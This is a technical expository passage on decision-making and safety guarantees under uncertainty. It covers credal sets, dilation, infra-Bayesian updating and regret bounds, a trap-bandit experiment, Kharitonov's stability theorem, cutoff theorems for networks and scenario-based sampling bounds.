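where r(a) is the reward from action a. This accounts for a pattern that Ellsberg's urn produces in many experiments. People prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution justifies both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Under maximin both make sense, since the lower probabilities are 1/3 against 0 and 2/3 against 1/3.

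Other decision rules use more of the distributions in the set. For example, suppose the probability that the valve's opening signal arrives is between 0.3 and 0.7. Bet A pays $10 if the signal arrives, bet B pays $10 if it doesn't, and option C pays $4 in either case.

| Rule | Which options it permits | Permitted here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The one with the highest lower expectation | C |
| E-admissibility (Levi) | Any that is best under at least one distribution in the set | A, B |
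| Maximality (Walley) | Any that no other option beats under every distribution | A, B, C |
| Hurwicz rule | The one with the highest weighted average of its lower and upper expectations | A, B (with equal weights) |

C is never the best option, because at every probability either A or B is worth at least $5. But neither A nor B is better than C throughout the range. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B is worth $5 whatever the probability. If this option is allowed, maximin ranks it above C, and maximality rules out C. Kosoy notes that randomizing can raise the guaranteed value like this only when the set has more than one member.

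One objection to maximin is that it is too cautious. If A were worth between $3.99 and $1,000, the rule would still choose C over A. One reply is that the set should exclude distributions that the evidence makes far-fetched. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed rating the reliability of each distribution and considering only those above a threshold, which can vary with the circumstances. This makes the rule less extreme, but someone must choose the threshold. The objection is weaker when the aim is to prove a safety limit, because a limit holds throughout a class only if it holds for the worst member.

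### Evidence that widens the bounds

When evidence E arrives, the standard rule conditions each distribution separately and discards any that gave E a probability of zero:

$$K_E = \{P(\cdot \mid E) : P \in K,\ P(E) > 0\}.$$

This can have a strange result. A valve is open half the time, and a lamp should light when it is open. But an electrician may have wired the lamp backwards, and nobody has any idea how likely that is. Let q be the probability that the wiring is correct, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and let the wiring be independent of the valve's position. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the probability that the valve is open is exactly 0.5. If the lamp is lit, the probability becomes

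$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{lit}) = \frac{0.5q}{0.5q + 0.5(1-q)} = q,$$

and if the lamp is dark, it becomes 1 − q. Whatever the lamp shows, the range widens from a single value to everything between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this dilation.

In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used a puzzle with the same structure to argue that credal sets are a defective model of belief. Someone who knows that her range will be 0 to 1 after looking, whatever she sees, should apparently have that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first is that the lamp is irrelevant only if q is exactly 0.5, and each distribution in the set responds to it correctly. The second is that a lit lamp and a dark one lead to different sets, a difference that the range alone doesn't show. If the lamp is lit, correct wiring would mean that the valve is open, and if it is dark, that the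 valve is closed, so inspecting the wiring would now settle whether the valve is open.

These replies convincingly defend credal sets as descriptions of belief, but they don't help someone who has to act before the inspection. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid the problem: changing the updating rule and excluding the sets that dilate.

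### Learning from complete ignorance

If a credal set starts with no information, evidence may never narrow it. The closing circuit fails 90 percent of the time if it is damaged and 10 percent of the time if it is not, so each failure multiplies the odds of damage by 9. But if the initial probability of damage can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is still 0 to 1 after a thousand failures. Updating leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, and the other probabilities still cover everything between them.

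Walley accepted this as a harmless consequence of starting with a trivial model, and pointed out that evidence can still change sets that are close to complete ignorance. If the probability of damage starts between 0.01 and 0.99, it lies between 0.083 and 0.999 after one failure and above 0.998 after five. Susanna Rinard argued that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would change the updating rule so that it drops distributions that made the evidence extremely improbable.

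Walley's reply requires a starting limit that does not come from the evidence. In this example the choice has a modest effect, because someone who starts at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 needs eight failures instead of five to reach the same lower bound. With scarce or ambiguous data, the starting limit could determine the result.

### Consistency over time

A person who applies maximin separately to each choice can reach a result she would have rejected at the outset. Adam Elga gave an example in 2010 with a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Each has an expected value between −$10 and $15, depending on the bias, so someone who applies maximin to each separately refuses both. Accepting both would have earned her $5 for certain.

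Elga concluded that rational beliefs must be precise. Other philosophers replied that some decision rules for credal sets forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. Even maximin forbids it if she knows that both bets are coming and compares whole plans, because accepting both has a lower expectation of $5 and refusing both has a lower expectation of zero.

Dilation causes a similar problem. Suppose a $4 ticket pays $10 if the valve is open. Before looking at the lamp, she values the ticket at exactly $5 and would buy it. After looking, whether the lamp is lit or dark, the ticket's lower expectation is zero and she would refuse it. She would therefore pay up to $1 not to look. This cannot happen to someone who maximizes expected value using a single distribution, since Irving Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes such a person expect to do worse.

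Planning ahead works here too, because the plan "buy the ticket whatever the lamp shows" is worth $1 for every value of q. But to carry it out, she must buy a ticket that may be worthless according to her updated set. She has to commit in advance or update in some other way, and *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) notes that no single operation counts as "the" update of an imprecise model. Enlarging the set can restore consistency, but it brings the extreme caution that Hansen and Sargent warned about. Aryal and colleagues use the infra-Bayesian update rule, which keeps later choices consistent with the original plan by carrying forward the value of the outcomes that the observation ruled out.

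## Infra-Bayesian models that describe only part of the world

The infra-Bayesian update rule belongs to a theory that Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy have been developing since 2020. In the examples so far, the analyst knew the credal set and only had to decide what to do with it. An infra-Bayesian learner starts with many candidate credal sets, none of which has to describe the environment completely, and must learn from experience which ones fit.

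### Why the truth is usually missing from the list

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a prior probability and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Realizability is the assumption that one of these hypotheses correctly describes the environment. If it holds, then under fairly general conditions the learner eventually does about as well as if it had known the truth. Without realizability, the learner can become almost certain of a false hypothesis.

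Suppose a learner assumes that a machine succeeds on each run with probability either 0.3 or 0.7, and starts with equal odds on the two. The real probability is 0.52. Each success multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3, and each failure divides them by the same factor. After 1,000 runs with 520 successes, the odds are (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion to one. The learner will now pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if the next run succeeds. It loses an average of 80 cents per ticket, and more data make it more confident in 0.7.

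A longer list of probabilities would fix this example, but no list is long enough for every environment. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy argued that a learner cannot use a perfect description of an environment that is more computationally complex than the learner. The real world is more complex than any learner in it, because it contains that learner and perhaps even more complex agents.

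Other agents cause difficulties even in simple games. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the "grain of truth" problem. Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But a strategy that does well against every strategy in H may not belong to H. If Bob plays a strategy outside H, Alice's assumption about him is false.

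The usual alternative is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best strategy on a given list. Kosoy and Pathak explain that this is often infeasible. Agnostic learning from labelled examples can take too much computation even where learning with realizability is easy, and an agent that learns agnostically from the results of its own actions usually needs too much data.

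### Hypotheses about part of the world

Appel and Kosoy's approach is to learn some properties of the environment rather than all of it. For example, every other bit in a stream might be 0, while an unknown process produces the rest. A learner that discovers this pattern can win every bet on the predictable bits and decline bets on the others. It needs no model of the unknown process, however complicated that process is.

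Kosoy applied the idea to bandit problems. In each round, an agent chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day and tries to minimize the time drivers spend at red lights. Two roads lead from a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. A hypothesis gives the expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. It does not specify how that total divides between the two destinations. The split may change every day and may depend on the weather, the films or even the lights.

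Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 200 trips on the crossing road. If every light is red for 30 seconds and green for 30, drivers wait an average of 7.5 seconds at each crossing. The total is 7,500 seconds, however the leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema. Now suppose the beach road gets 40 seconds of green and 20 of red, and the cinema road gets the reverse. The total falls to 5,333 seconds if everyone goes to the beach but rises to 11,333 if everyone goes to the cinema. Equal lights are better under the maximin rule because their worst-case total is lower. The algorithm has to learn the numbers 600 and 200, but it doesn't try to learn how the leisure trips divide.

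A partial hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each action x. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls h true if, after every possible history and for every action x, the real distribution of outcomes lies in h(x). That distribution can vary within h(x) from one round to the next and can depend on everything the learner has done. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as a vague one and a more detailed one.

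Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe how objects move when the robot pushes them, but only a set of probability distributions can describe people's behaviour, which may change because of what the robot did earlier.

### How the offset works

A learner has to update its credal sets as it goes, and updating each distribution separately can make it abandon a good plan, as the ticket buyer did after looking at the lamp. Appel and Kosoy's solution was to attach extra information to each distribution. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and observations, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, neither of them negative. If f is the total reward of each history, the affine measure gives it the value

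$$a(f) = \lambda\,E_\mu[f] + b.$$

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures that meets some technical conditions. Its lower expectation is the smallest value that any measure in the set gives. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

When the agent observes an event, the update rule changes each affine measure as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr).$$

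L is 1 for histories in which the event happens and 0 for the rest. Multiplying μ by L removes the histories that the observation has ruled out, without rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The function g gives the reward that the agent's plan earns in each history, so the offset increases by the expected reward from the removed histories. The agent then shifts and rescales all the affine measures by the same amounts, so that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. This last step doesn't change which action is best.

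An example by Diffractor and Vanessa shows why the offset is necessary. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, Copy or Reverse Heads, and assigns no probabilities to them. In Copy, it earns 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads" if the coin shows heads, and 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails.

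The best plan without randomizing is to say "tails" every time. Its expected reward is 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so it guarantees at least 0.5. Naming the side the coin shows earns 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so if the agent simply conditions on it, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Each answer then has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

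The offsets break the tie. The plan to say "tails" after tails was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads, and these values become the offsets. The scale factor is 0.5 in both environments because heads had probability 0.5.

| Answer after heads | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
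| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned, and the two worst cases equal those of the complete plans. If the agent can randomize in a way the environment cannot predict, it does even better by saying "heads" a quarter of the time after heads, which guarantees 0.625. An agent that chooses by the updated values does the same.

With the same method, the ticket buyer keeps to her plan. When the lamp is lit, buying the $4 ticket contributes 0.5(10q − 4) dollars, and the purchase she would have made if the lamp had been dark contributes 0.5(10(1 − q) − 4). These add up to $1 for every value of q, so she buys. If she refused, the total could be as low as −$2.

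The agent's choice therefore depends on what it would have done in a situation that did not arise, which some people will find strange. Suppose the agent in the coin example had made the mistake of committing itself to saying "heads" after tails. The offsets would then be 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, and after heads the best answer would be "heads". The agent's current situation is the same, but any rule that always agrees with the best original plan has to take the commitment into account, because the worst case of a plan depends on all of its parts together.

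If an infradistribution contains only one affine measure, the update rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four simple bandit problems. Their infra-Bayesian agent behaved identically to a Bayesian agent given the same hypotheses and random numbers. The update is also linear, so a program can store and update only the corners of the set.

### Regret against the worst case

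Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward it misses compared with some benchmark. In infra-Bayesianism, the benchmark is what an agent could guarantee in each round if it knew the true hypothesis h\* but not what the environment would choose within it. With r(x, y) as the reward when action x leads to outcome y, the benchmark and the regret over T rounds are

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad R_T = T\,V^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right].$$

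If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√T, so after 10,000 rounds it is a tenth of what it was after 100.

This benchmark can be easy to meet. Aryal and colleagues tested an agent on two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. If the chances were in fact fixed at 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, the agent would earn 0.3 less per round on average than it could, but it would still have no regret by this definition. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour on the grounds that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payments.

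A learner with more hypotheses can be less passive. Suppose its list also includes the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with probability 0.7. In the case just described, that hypothesis is also true, and it guarantees 0.7 per round. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret for every hypothesis on its list earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. It therefore takes advantage of a harmless environment to the extent that its hypotheses can describe what makes it harmless.

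Measuring regret against the best action in hindsight would be stricter, but Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that in some problems this regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

### The bounds of 2024 and 2025

Kosoy's 2024 algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not contradicted. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome allows it to narrow the set substantially, then picks again. An overoptimistic hypothesis adds only limited regret because rewards below its guarantee help to eliminate it. Over T rounds, regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even if there are infinitely many arms.

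The proof requires that a hypothesis restrict only the expected outcome, through linear equations with a limited number of unknown parameters. The traffic hypothesis has this form, with two unknown totals. Kosoy reports that simple inequality hypotheses, such as that an arm's average reward is at least 0.4, often lead to poor bounds. This is a limitation because many safety requirements are inequalities.

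Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 and worked out which problems of this kind a learner can solve with regret that grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power less than 1. For the bandits in the earlier paper, they reduced the dependence on the number of unknown parameters, Z, from Z² to Z.

The learner predicts outcomes with a method that resembles a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the method sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis reliably profits whenever the odds conflict with it. Since no bettor can own more than the total wealth, the odds cannot conflict with a true hypothesis for long. Another bettor profits when the odds overestimate the reward, which keeps the predictions from being too optimistic.

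Appel and Kosoy also obtained a bound for robust Markov decision processes that the agent has to learn while acting in them. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). But the algorithm could take an impractical amount of computation, and they left open whether a fast algorithm could achieve similar regret.

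### A fast learner for one linear case

Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a class of bandits. Each action x is a point in a ball, such as a disc or a sphere with its interior, and each outcome y is a point in another ball. The reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis consists of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy:

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0.$$

The learner knows the reward function but not the matrices B and C or the vector d.

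Another condition is that the set of solutions to these equations must not be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1, the equation fixes the height of the expected outcome, and the reward is its horizontal position. At height 1, the only possible point is the top of the disc, where the reward is 0. At height 0.99, the worst possible reward is −0.14, so an error of 0.01 in the learned height would change the worst case by 0.14. Near the middle of the disc, the same error would make almost no difference.

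The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes it considers possible. The ellipsoid starts small, which makes the learner optimistic. In the simpler of two versions, if the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise it chooses the action with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes in the ellipsoid. It plays the chosen action for a block of a fixed number of rounds, and if the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds in a block. In every block that doesn't lead to an enlargement, the average reward is close to V\* or above it.

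The learner may never find out everything the true hypothesis allows. This does no harm, because outcomes the environment never produces cannot reduce the reward.

The simpler version has regret of order T^(2/3). The final version takes outcomes outside the ellipsoid into account from the start and ends a block as soon as the average has strayed far enough. This reduces the regret to order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the authors' notes. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can improve on order √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already have this limit.

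The computation takes polynomial time because the search for the best worst-case action reduces to a quadratic problem with a fixed number of constraints, which a known algorithm solves efficiently. The search becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations may contain products of actions and outcomes.

The simplex is probably the most important of these cases, because all the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month and observes which of three symptoms occur. The symptoms can occur in eight combinations, so the distributions over them form a simplex.

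In all three cases, the difficulty arises before any learning, because finding the action with the best worst case is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem where finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues compared infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents in a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which arm is better. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000, which counts as a catastrophe. Judging by the published figures, each run had 100 pulls, and each pull of the better arm in a risky world had a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

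Both kinds of agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and assumed the worst case. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the arm with the highest estimated value.

| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
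|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret here is measured against an agent that knows everything about the world, which is a stricter benchmark than V\*. When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent with a wrong prior still had a catastrophe in 64.5 percent of runs when it explored by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it.

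When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent was too cautious. It usually settled on the worse arm, which lost it 0.4 per pull. Even allowing for the rare risky worlds, always pulling the better arm would have led to an average regret of about 10 per run, compared with about 40 for always pulling the worse one.

The Bayesian agent's prior had to be very wrong to produce the 65 percent. The better arm is worth 0.7 in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better will avoid it if it puts the probability of a risky world above 4 percent. A designer who had no idea whether the world was risky would be unlikely to set that probability at 1 percent, and an even prior would have made the agent about as cautious as the maximin rule does.

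The experiment also does not test the problem that motivated the theory. Safe and risky worlds were both among the Bayesian agents' hypotheses, so realizability held and only the prior was wrong. A closer test would put the agents in a world described by some partial hypothesis but by none of the complete ones. Aryal and colleagues present their program as a proof of concept. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which the agent's actions do not change the state of the world.

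### A partial hypothesis still has to be true

All the regret bounds assume that the list contains at least one true partial hypothesis. This is easier to believe than ordinary realizability, because a hypothesis that makes fewer claims has fewer ways to be wrong. But every hypothesis on the list could still be false. The traffic hypothesis, for example, would be false if rain reduced the expected total of leisure trips, regardless of how the trips were split between the beach and the cinema.

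A vaguer hypothesis could allow for the rain, but it would guarantee less, as any larger class would. If the total could be anything from 600 to 800 trips, the worst-case total wait with equal lights would rise from 7,500 to 9,000 seconds. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but its V\* is usually so low that having no regret against it guarantees little.

Small errors can also matter over many rounds. If outcomes vary by about 1, a steady deviation of 0.01 becomes noticeable after roughly 10,000 rounds. Kosoy's algorithm could then discard a hypothesis accurate enough to be useful. If it discarded every hypothesis, it would have no basis for choosing an arm, but the designers would at least know that their class was wrong, as they would after a failed test of the kind Smith and Doyle proposed.

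Even if a hypothesis on the list is true, a regret bound limits the expected total loss over many rounds and does not rule out serious harm in any one of them. The infra-Bayesian agent had catastrophes in 4 percent of runs in the mostly risky setting because it had to pull the arms to learn which one was trapped. The bounds also depend on the learner having many comparable attempts. In the bandit problems, the same hypothesis applies in every round, and in Appel and Kosoy's result for Markov decision processes, every episode begins in the same state. If an early mistake could permanently damage the system, a true hypothesis would have to allow for the damaged behaviour in every round, so its guarantee would be weak.

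## When a few models settle the class, and what random samples show

For some classes of models, even infinite ones, a theorem shows that if a few particular members have a property, all the others do too. An engineer can then prove the property for the whole class by checking those few. She may check fewer models than a climate scientist comparing a small ensemble, but the theorem extends her result to the rest of the class.

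### Kharitonov's four polynomials

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns stability. A linear system with constant coefficients has a characteristic polynomial

$$p(s) = a_0 + a_1 s + a_2 s^2 + \dots + a_n s^n,$$

and the system is stable exactly when every root of p has a negative real part. Suppose an engineer knows only that each coefficient aᵢ lies between a lower limit aᵢ⁻ and an upper limit aᵢ⁺. In 1978 Vladimir Kharitonov proved that all the polynomials in this class are stable if and only if four of them are:

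$$\begin{aligned} k_1 &= a_0^- + a_1^- s + a_2^+ s^2 + a_3^+ s^3 + \cdots \\ k_2 &= a_0^+ + a_1^- s + a_2^- s^2 + a_3^+ s^3 + \cdots \\ k_3 &= a_0^+ + a_1^+ s + a_2^- s^2 + a_3^- s^3 + \cdots \\ k_4 &= a_0^- + a_1^+ s + a_2^+ s^2 + a_3^- s^3 + \cdots \end{aligned}$$

The coefficients in each polynomial repeat the cycle low, low, high, high, starting at a different point. Four polynomials are enough for any degree, so the engineer doesn't need to check other combinations of extreme values.

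One example is the class of cubics s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with a₂ between 2 and 3, a₁ between 4 and 5, and a₀ between 1 and 6. Because the coefficients are all positive, a cubic in this class is stable exactly when a₂a₁ is greater than a₀.

| Polynomial | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₂a₁ | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| k₂ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| k₃ | 6 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
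| k₄ | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | Yes |

So every cubic in the class is stable. If a₀ could be as high as 9, k₂ would be unstable, and because k₂ belongs to the class, it would be a counterexample.

To see why four are enough, put s = jω, as for transfer functions. Even powers of s then affect only the real part of the result and odd powers only the imaginary part:

$$p(j\omega) = (a_0 - a_2\omega^2 + a_4\omega^4 - \cdots) + j\,(a_1\omega - a_3\omega^3 + \cdots).$$

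Because the coefficients vary independently, the values of p(jω) at each frequency fill a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. Its corners are the values of the four polynomials. As with feedback loops, the class can contain both stable and unstable members only if some member has a self-sustaining wave. At that wave's frequency, the member's p(jω) is zero, so the rectangle contains zero.

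Suppose the four polynomials are stable. At ω = 0 the rectangle is a segment of the positive real line, so zero is outside it. Zero would have to cross a side to get inside at some higher frequency. Suppose it is on the bottom side, with k₁ to its left and k₂ to its right. The value of a stable polynomial always turns anticlockwise around zero as the frequency rises, so k₁ must be moving down and k₂ up. But k₁ and k₂ are the ends of a horizontal side, so they always have the same height. Zero therefore cannot cross the bottom, and the same reasoning rules out the other sides.

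In *Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop*, Stefan, Welters and Elsinger (2025) give a short algebraic proof based on the same turning motion. Their version also covers classes in which the leading coefficient may be zero, so some members can have a lower degree than others.

### When coefficients share a parameter

The rectangle argument applies only when the coefficients vary independently. In a control loop they often don't, because one physical quantity can appear in several of them. Keel (1993), in *Robust Control with Structured Perturbations*, gives this as the reason Kharitonov's theorem on its own has limited use in control.

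Suppose a loop has the characteristic polynomial

$$s^3 + 2s^2 + qs + q,$$

where q is a gain between 1 and 3. It is stable for every such q, since 2q is greater than q. An engineer who gives the last two coefficients separate ranges from 1 to 3 has to check k₂ = s³ + 2s² + s + 3, which is unstable. But this polynomial would need the gain to be 1 and 3 at the same time, so it is not a real counterexample. As with any over-approximation, only a pass would have been conclusive.

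It may seem better to keep q as a single parameter and check the two ends of its range. That can go wrong in the more dangerous direction. Consider

$$s^3 + qs^2 + qs + (4q - 3.5), \qquad 1 \le q \le 3.$$

This is stable when q² is greater than 4q − 3.5. The two sides are 1 and 0.5 at q = 1, and 9 and 8.5 at q = 3, so both ends of the range are stable. At q = 2 they are 4 and 4.5, so the middle is unstable. The unstable values lie between about 1.29 and 2.71 and make up 71 percent of the range from 1 to 3.

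Keel describes a theorem under which checking the two ends is enough if the difference between the end polynomials has one of several forms, including any multiple of a first-order term such as s + 1. In the first example q multiplies s + 1, so checking q = 1 and q = 3 would have been a valid proof. In the second it multiplies s² + s + 4, which has none of these forms. *Extreme Point Results for Robust Stability of Nested Polynomial Families* (An, Liu and Manton, 2005) extends a more general condition, which limits how fast the phase of the difference can grow with frequency.

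When the coefficients share several parameters, engineers can use the edge theorem. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kharitonov polynomial theory* states it for coefficients that depend linearly on the parameters. The whole class is stable if and only if every polynomial on certain edges of the class is stable. Each edge is easy to check because only one parameter varies along it, but a box with k parameters has k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ edges, which is 12 for three parameters and 5,120 for ten.

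In 1989, Chapellat and Bhattacharyya avoided this growth for a common arrangement, a fixed controller connected to a system whose coefficients vary independently. Checking at most 32 line segments is then enough, however many coefficients are uncertain. In one of Keel's examples, with three uncertain coefficients, the engineer has to check four segments instead of 12. For some simple controllers, Barmish, Hollot and colleagues showed in *Extreme point results for robust stabilization of interval plants* (1992) that no segments need checking. Under a certain condition, 16 combinations of extreme values are enough, and sometimes eight. They applied the result to an experimental oblique-wing aircraft.

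### Cutoffs for networks of any size

A communication protocol may have to work for any number of computers, and each number gives a different model. Esparza's *Keeping a Crowd Safe* surveys methods for verifying such systems when all the components run the same program. Software can search all the states of a network of any one size, but Esparza points out that checking sizes one at a time covers only finitely many of them.

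With a cutoff theorem, checking the small networks is enough to prove a property for the whole class. The theorem gives a size c such that if the property holds in every network with up to c components, it also holds in all larger ones.

Suppose each machine in a network is idle, ready or failed. An idle machine can become ready at any time, and a ready machine can fail if two others are ready. No machine can fail in a network of one or two, so a tester who stopped there would think the design safe, but a machine can fail in a network of three. The cutoff is three because a failure involves only three machines, and three machines on their own can repeat the steps that led to the first failure in a larger network. If a failure required nine other ready machines, every network of up to nine would pass and the cutoff would be ten. The tester has to work out the cutoff from the rules, because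 it can't be inferred from successful tests of small networks.

In 1995, Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi studied rings of identical programs that pass a token around. They proved that a property of any two programs, such as "no two are ever printing at once", holds in rings of every size if it holds in rings of up to four programs. The theorem applies only if the token carries no data and the property does not count individual steps.

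No method can find a cutoff for every kind of network. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that the general problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can always determine whether a property holds at every size. This follows because a row of N programs can imitate a computer with N cells of memory. The property "the imitated computation never finishes" holds at every size exactly when the computation would run for ever with unlimited memory, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a computation will do so.

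Every family of networks trivially has a cutoff. If some network fails, the size of the smallest failing network is a cutoff, and if none fails, any size is. But no general method can find cutoffs, because checking the networks up to the cutoff would then solve an undecidable problem. Theorists therefore have to prove cutoffs separately for particular kinds of network.

### What random samples show

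When no theorem identifies the decisive models, an analyst can draw models from the class at random. Suppose that a share ε of the class fails. One random draw passes with probability 1 − ε, and N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. If all N do pass, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that

$$\varepsilon \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N},$$

because with any larger share of failing models, the chance of N passes would have been below 5 percent.

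| Models sampled, all passing | Largest share that may fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% |

For large samples the limit is roughly 3/N. It does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many parameters they have.

Testing random values of p would have served the valve's analyst much better than testing the two ends of the range. Only 13 percent of the values between 0.3 and 0.7 meet the limit of 0.22, so two values drawn uniformly at random would both have passed less than 2 percent of the time.

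The "share" in this calculation is a share of the distribution the analyst samples from. Suppose 1,000 values of a parameter, drawn uniformly at random, all pass, so that up to 0.3 percent of the range could still fail, and suppose the failing values lie at one end. If a manufacturing fault pushes the parameter into that region throughout a batch, every unit will fail. The bound applies to real systems only if they vary in the same way as the samples. If the samples come from weather records, for instance, next year's weather must resemble those records.

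The formula doesn't apply to models that people chose or built by hand, because nobody drew them from a known distribution and their errors may be related, as with climate models. Even if five climate models that agree had been drawn at random from a well-defined class, up to 45 percent of that class could still disagree with them.

### Sampling uncertain Markov models

The scenario approach applies this kind of reasoning to models with uncertain parameters. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses it for Markov decision processes whose parameters follow an unknown distribution that an analyst can sample. The main example is a drone that must carry a load through a valley without hitting obstacles. The parameters describe how the wind affects the drone in each part of the valley. A proof for the whole class would fail if the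 class included a rare storm in which no policy was safe, so Badings and colleagues instead ask on what share of days the drone can fly safely.

In the simplest version, the analyst solves N sampled models and uses the worst result as the limit. With confidence β, a new sample will stay within that limit with probability at least (1 − β)^(1/N). The formula is the same as before, but the limit now depends on the samples. In a small example with ten samples, the highest probability of reaching a certain state was 0.142. With 90 percent confidence, at least 79 percent of the parameter values give a probability no higher than that.

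If the limit is fixed beforehand, some samples may break it. When k of the N samples do, Badings and colleagues bound the satisfying share from below by the number t that solves

$$\frac{1-\beta}{N} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} (1-t)^i\, t^{N-i}.$$

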